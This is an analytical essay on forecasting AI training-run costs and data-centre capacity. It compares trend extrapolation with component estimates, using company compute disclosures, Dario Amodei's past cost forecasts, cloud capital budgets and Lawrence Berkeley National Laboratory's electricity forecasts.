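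Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual in devoting a small share of its R&D compute spending to final training runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had just disclosed their research computing costs in order to sell shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs for each company's released models, using much the same method as Epoch AI had used for OpenAI's.

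| Company | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

All three ratios are above the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assumed. MiniMax's ratio depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only estimate its training cost at between $5 million and $51 million. They expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs because they can copy what has worked elsewhere, which fits MiniMax but not Z.ai.

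Estimates also depend on what counts as training cost. When a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, the cost of the larger model may or may not count towards the smaller one's training. A component estimate has to explicitly include or exclude that cost, whereas a trend line carries over the assumptions behind each of its data points.

### Dario Amodei's forecasts

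Amodei forecast much faster growth in an April 2024 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. According to The Decoder, he said that models already in use had cost around $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two or three, and that those then in training, for release later that year or early in 2025, would cost closer to $1 billion. He expected runs in 2025 and 2026 to approach $5 billion to $10 billion. Amodei was counting the rent on the chips, so his figures should be compared with rental estimates.

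The $100 million figure was about right, judging by GPT-4's rental cost, but the $1 billion figure was probably too high. If the errors in Epoch AI's three inputs for GPT-4.5 (chips, days and rent) are independent and log-normal, there is an 80% chance that the run cost between $200 million and $750 million, and about a 3% chance that it cost more than $1 billion. Grok 3, another model from early 2025, used almost as much computation as Grok 4 and probably cost about $450 million.

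Amodei said "closer" to $1 billion, and $390 million is nearer to $1 billion than to $100 million in ratio terms. But Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost only a few tens of millions of dollars.

The forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion was too high for 2025. OpenAI's total budget for research and training compute that year was about $9 billion. If final training runs accounted for 9.6% to 22.6% of that budget, as they did at the three companies in the table, they cost $0.9 billion to $2.0 billion for all of OpenAI's models combined.

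The evidence for 2026 is less direct. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on research and training compute in the first half of the year, and about $7.4 billion in the third quarter if it kept the same split of compute between research and customers. A single $5 billion run would have used 36% of the total for those three quarters. Alphabet could more easily afford a run of that size, but Epoch AI's database listed none close to it by July.

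Amodei's cost projections rose during 2024. In a later interview summarised by Marketing AI Institute, he put current training runs at around $1 billion and expected them to cost a few billion the next year and more than $10 billion in 2026.

Extrapolating computation instead of cost is one way to reach forecasts this high. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If each dollar buys 38% more computation every year, the rate Cottier and colleagues used, costs grow 3.6-fold a year. Starting from $40 million in March 2023, that gives $5.2 billion by January 2027. Two trends from closely related data, both reasonable in 2024, therefore lead to costs that differ by a factor of five within four years.

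Amodei's forecast of AI capabilities was more accurate. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced roughly as expected, give or take a year or two. The gains had required less spending on final runs than Amodei had predicted.

### Capital spending and gigawatts

A top-down estimate for the whole industry can start from the budgets of the largest cloud companies. In early 2026 Amazon planned to spend $200 billion that year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Adding Microsoft and Oracle brings the total to roughly $600 billion to $700 billion. At $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, that would buy 13 to 20 gigawatts if all of it went to AI.

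The best counts of actual capacity come from satellite images and construction permits. In November 2025, Epoch AI tracked 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026, it was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44%. Estimates of the world total therefore have to use other evidence, such as chip sales.

Stanford HAI puts the world's AI data-centre capacity at 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, and a rough calculation turns that into an estimate for 2026:

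- At the largest sites, computing power has doubled every seven months and electrical power every ten, so computing per watt has improved about 1.4-fold a year.
- Total AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year. After allowing for efficiency, electrical capacity grew about 2.3-fold, so developers added roughly 17 of the 29.6 gigawatts within a year.
- The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.75-fold in electrical terms. That implies about 29 gigawatts of additions worldwide in 2026.
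- Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they account for the same share of additions, they add about 21 gigawatts.

The result is just above the 13 to 20 gigawatts that their budgets would buy. The agreement is encouraging, but several errors could be offsetting one another. Not all the spending is for AI, and Amazon's budget also covers warehouses. Some of the money pays for capacity that will open in later years, since the large sites that Epoch AI tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt after construction began. In the other direction, Google and Amazon design many of their own chips and pay less for them than for Nvidia's, so a gigawatt costs them less than the component estimates suggest.

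A third estimate uses national statistics. Epoch AI calculates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. In an economy of about $31 trillion, that is $430 billion a year, enough for 9 to 12 gigawatts in the United States. This is consistent with the company budgets, which also cover other countries.

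The satellite count is most useful for individual sites. Epoch AI expected five sites to pass one gigawatt each during 2026. Even if their owners had built all five gigawatts that year, at about $30 billion per gigawatt, the cost would have been only $150 billion, less than a quarter of the five companies' combined budgets. A forecast based on these sites alone would miss most of the spending.

### An older test: electricity forecasts

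Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has estimated American data-centre electricity use from equipment counts since long before anyone priced AI training. Its researchers estimate how many servers, storage drives and network devices are installed, multiply each count by the power per device, and add cooling and other losses.

According to the 2016 *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, electricity use by U.S. data centers rose about 90% from 2000 to 2005, 24% over the next five years, and only 4% from 2010 to 2014, when it reached 70 billion kilowatt-hours. The report forecast 73 billion for 2020. Extending the 2000 to 2005 growth rate would have given about 370 billion. The report's equipment count showed that growth had slowed because companies were adding fewer servers, using each one more fully, and moving work to large, efficient cloud sites.

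The forecast held at first. The laboratory's 2024 report, which revised the older figures downward, found that electricity use stayed flat at about 60 billion kilowatt-hours from 2014 to 2016. Use then rose to 76 billion in 2018 and 176 billion in 2023. Growth at a constant annual rate between 2018 and 2023 would put 2020 use at about 106 billion, 45% above the forecast.

The electricity used by AI servers themselves grew from less than 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 2017 to more than 40 billion in 2023. This growth was about 40% of the total increase since 2018, and perhaps half once cooling is included. The number of ordinary servers had also begun to grow again, which added to the increase.

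The 2016 forecast failed because its equipment list had no large category for AI servers. A trend line would not have avoided the error, since extending the slow growth of 2010 to 2014 gives almost the same number for 2020. The equipment method was easier to correct, though, because the researchers could add the new servers to the list, along with their shipments and power draw.

The 2024 report projects 325 billion to 580 billion kilowatt-hours for 2028, depending mainly on how many AI chips companies install and how heavily they use them. Extending the 2018 to 2023 growth rate gives about 410 billion, which is within that range. The equipment count narrows the forecast very little here because its most important input, future chip purchases, is itself a guess about spending.

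### When each method works better

Extrapolation reflects how much people are willing to spend, which component estimates leave out. In Amodei's account of buying data centres, reported by Fortune, Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at around $10 billion, while a new data centre took one to two years to build or reserve. A component model could estimate the cost of each gigawatt, but not whether customers would pay for it. By the third quarter Anthropic was earning $17.0 billion in three months, so planning around the growth rate would have worked better than assuming that sales would stay near $10 billion.

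Extrapolation also takes little effort, and it still works when an error affects all the data equally. It works best for broad totals over a year or two. It can't show when spending will hit a limit. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the five cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Companies can borrow to keep spending, and in August Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It based that conclusion on a study of Anthropic's arrangements, not on extrapolation.

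Component estimates do better than spending extrapolations when prices or designs change. A budget of $650 billion buys about 19 gigawatts at $35 billion per gigawatt, but about 14 at the $47 billion expected for Vera Rubin sites. A forecaster who assumed a constant price would therefore overstate the new capacity by a third. Component estimates also show when two totals grow at different rates. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Component estimates can also rule out possibilities, as OpenAI's 2025 budget rules out a $5 billion training run.

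For the next large training runs, combining the methods is better than using either alone. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter ran at about $39 billion a year. If three-quarters of that goes to research and training, and final runs take between 9.6% and 22.6% of that amount, Anthropic would spend $2.8 billion to $6.7 billion a year on final runs. If half of that went to one model, the run would cost $1.4 billion to $3.3 billion. Extending the 2.4-fold trend gives $2.7 billion for the end of 2027, which is inside that range. The weakest input is the share spent on final runs, which comes from three other companies.
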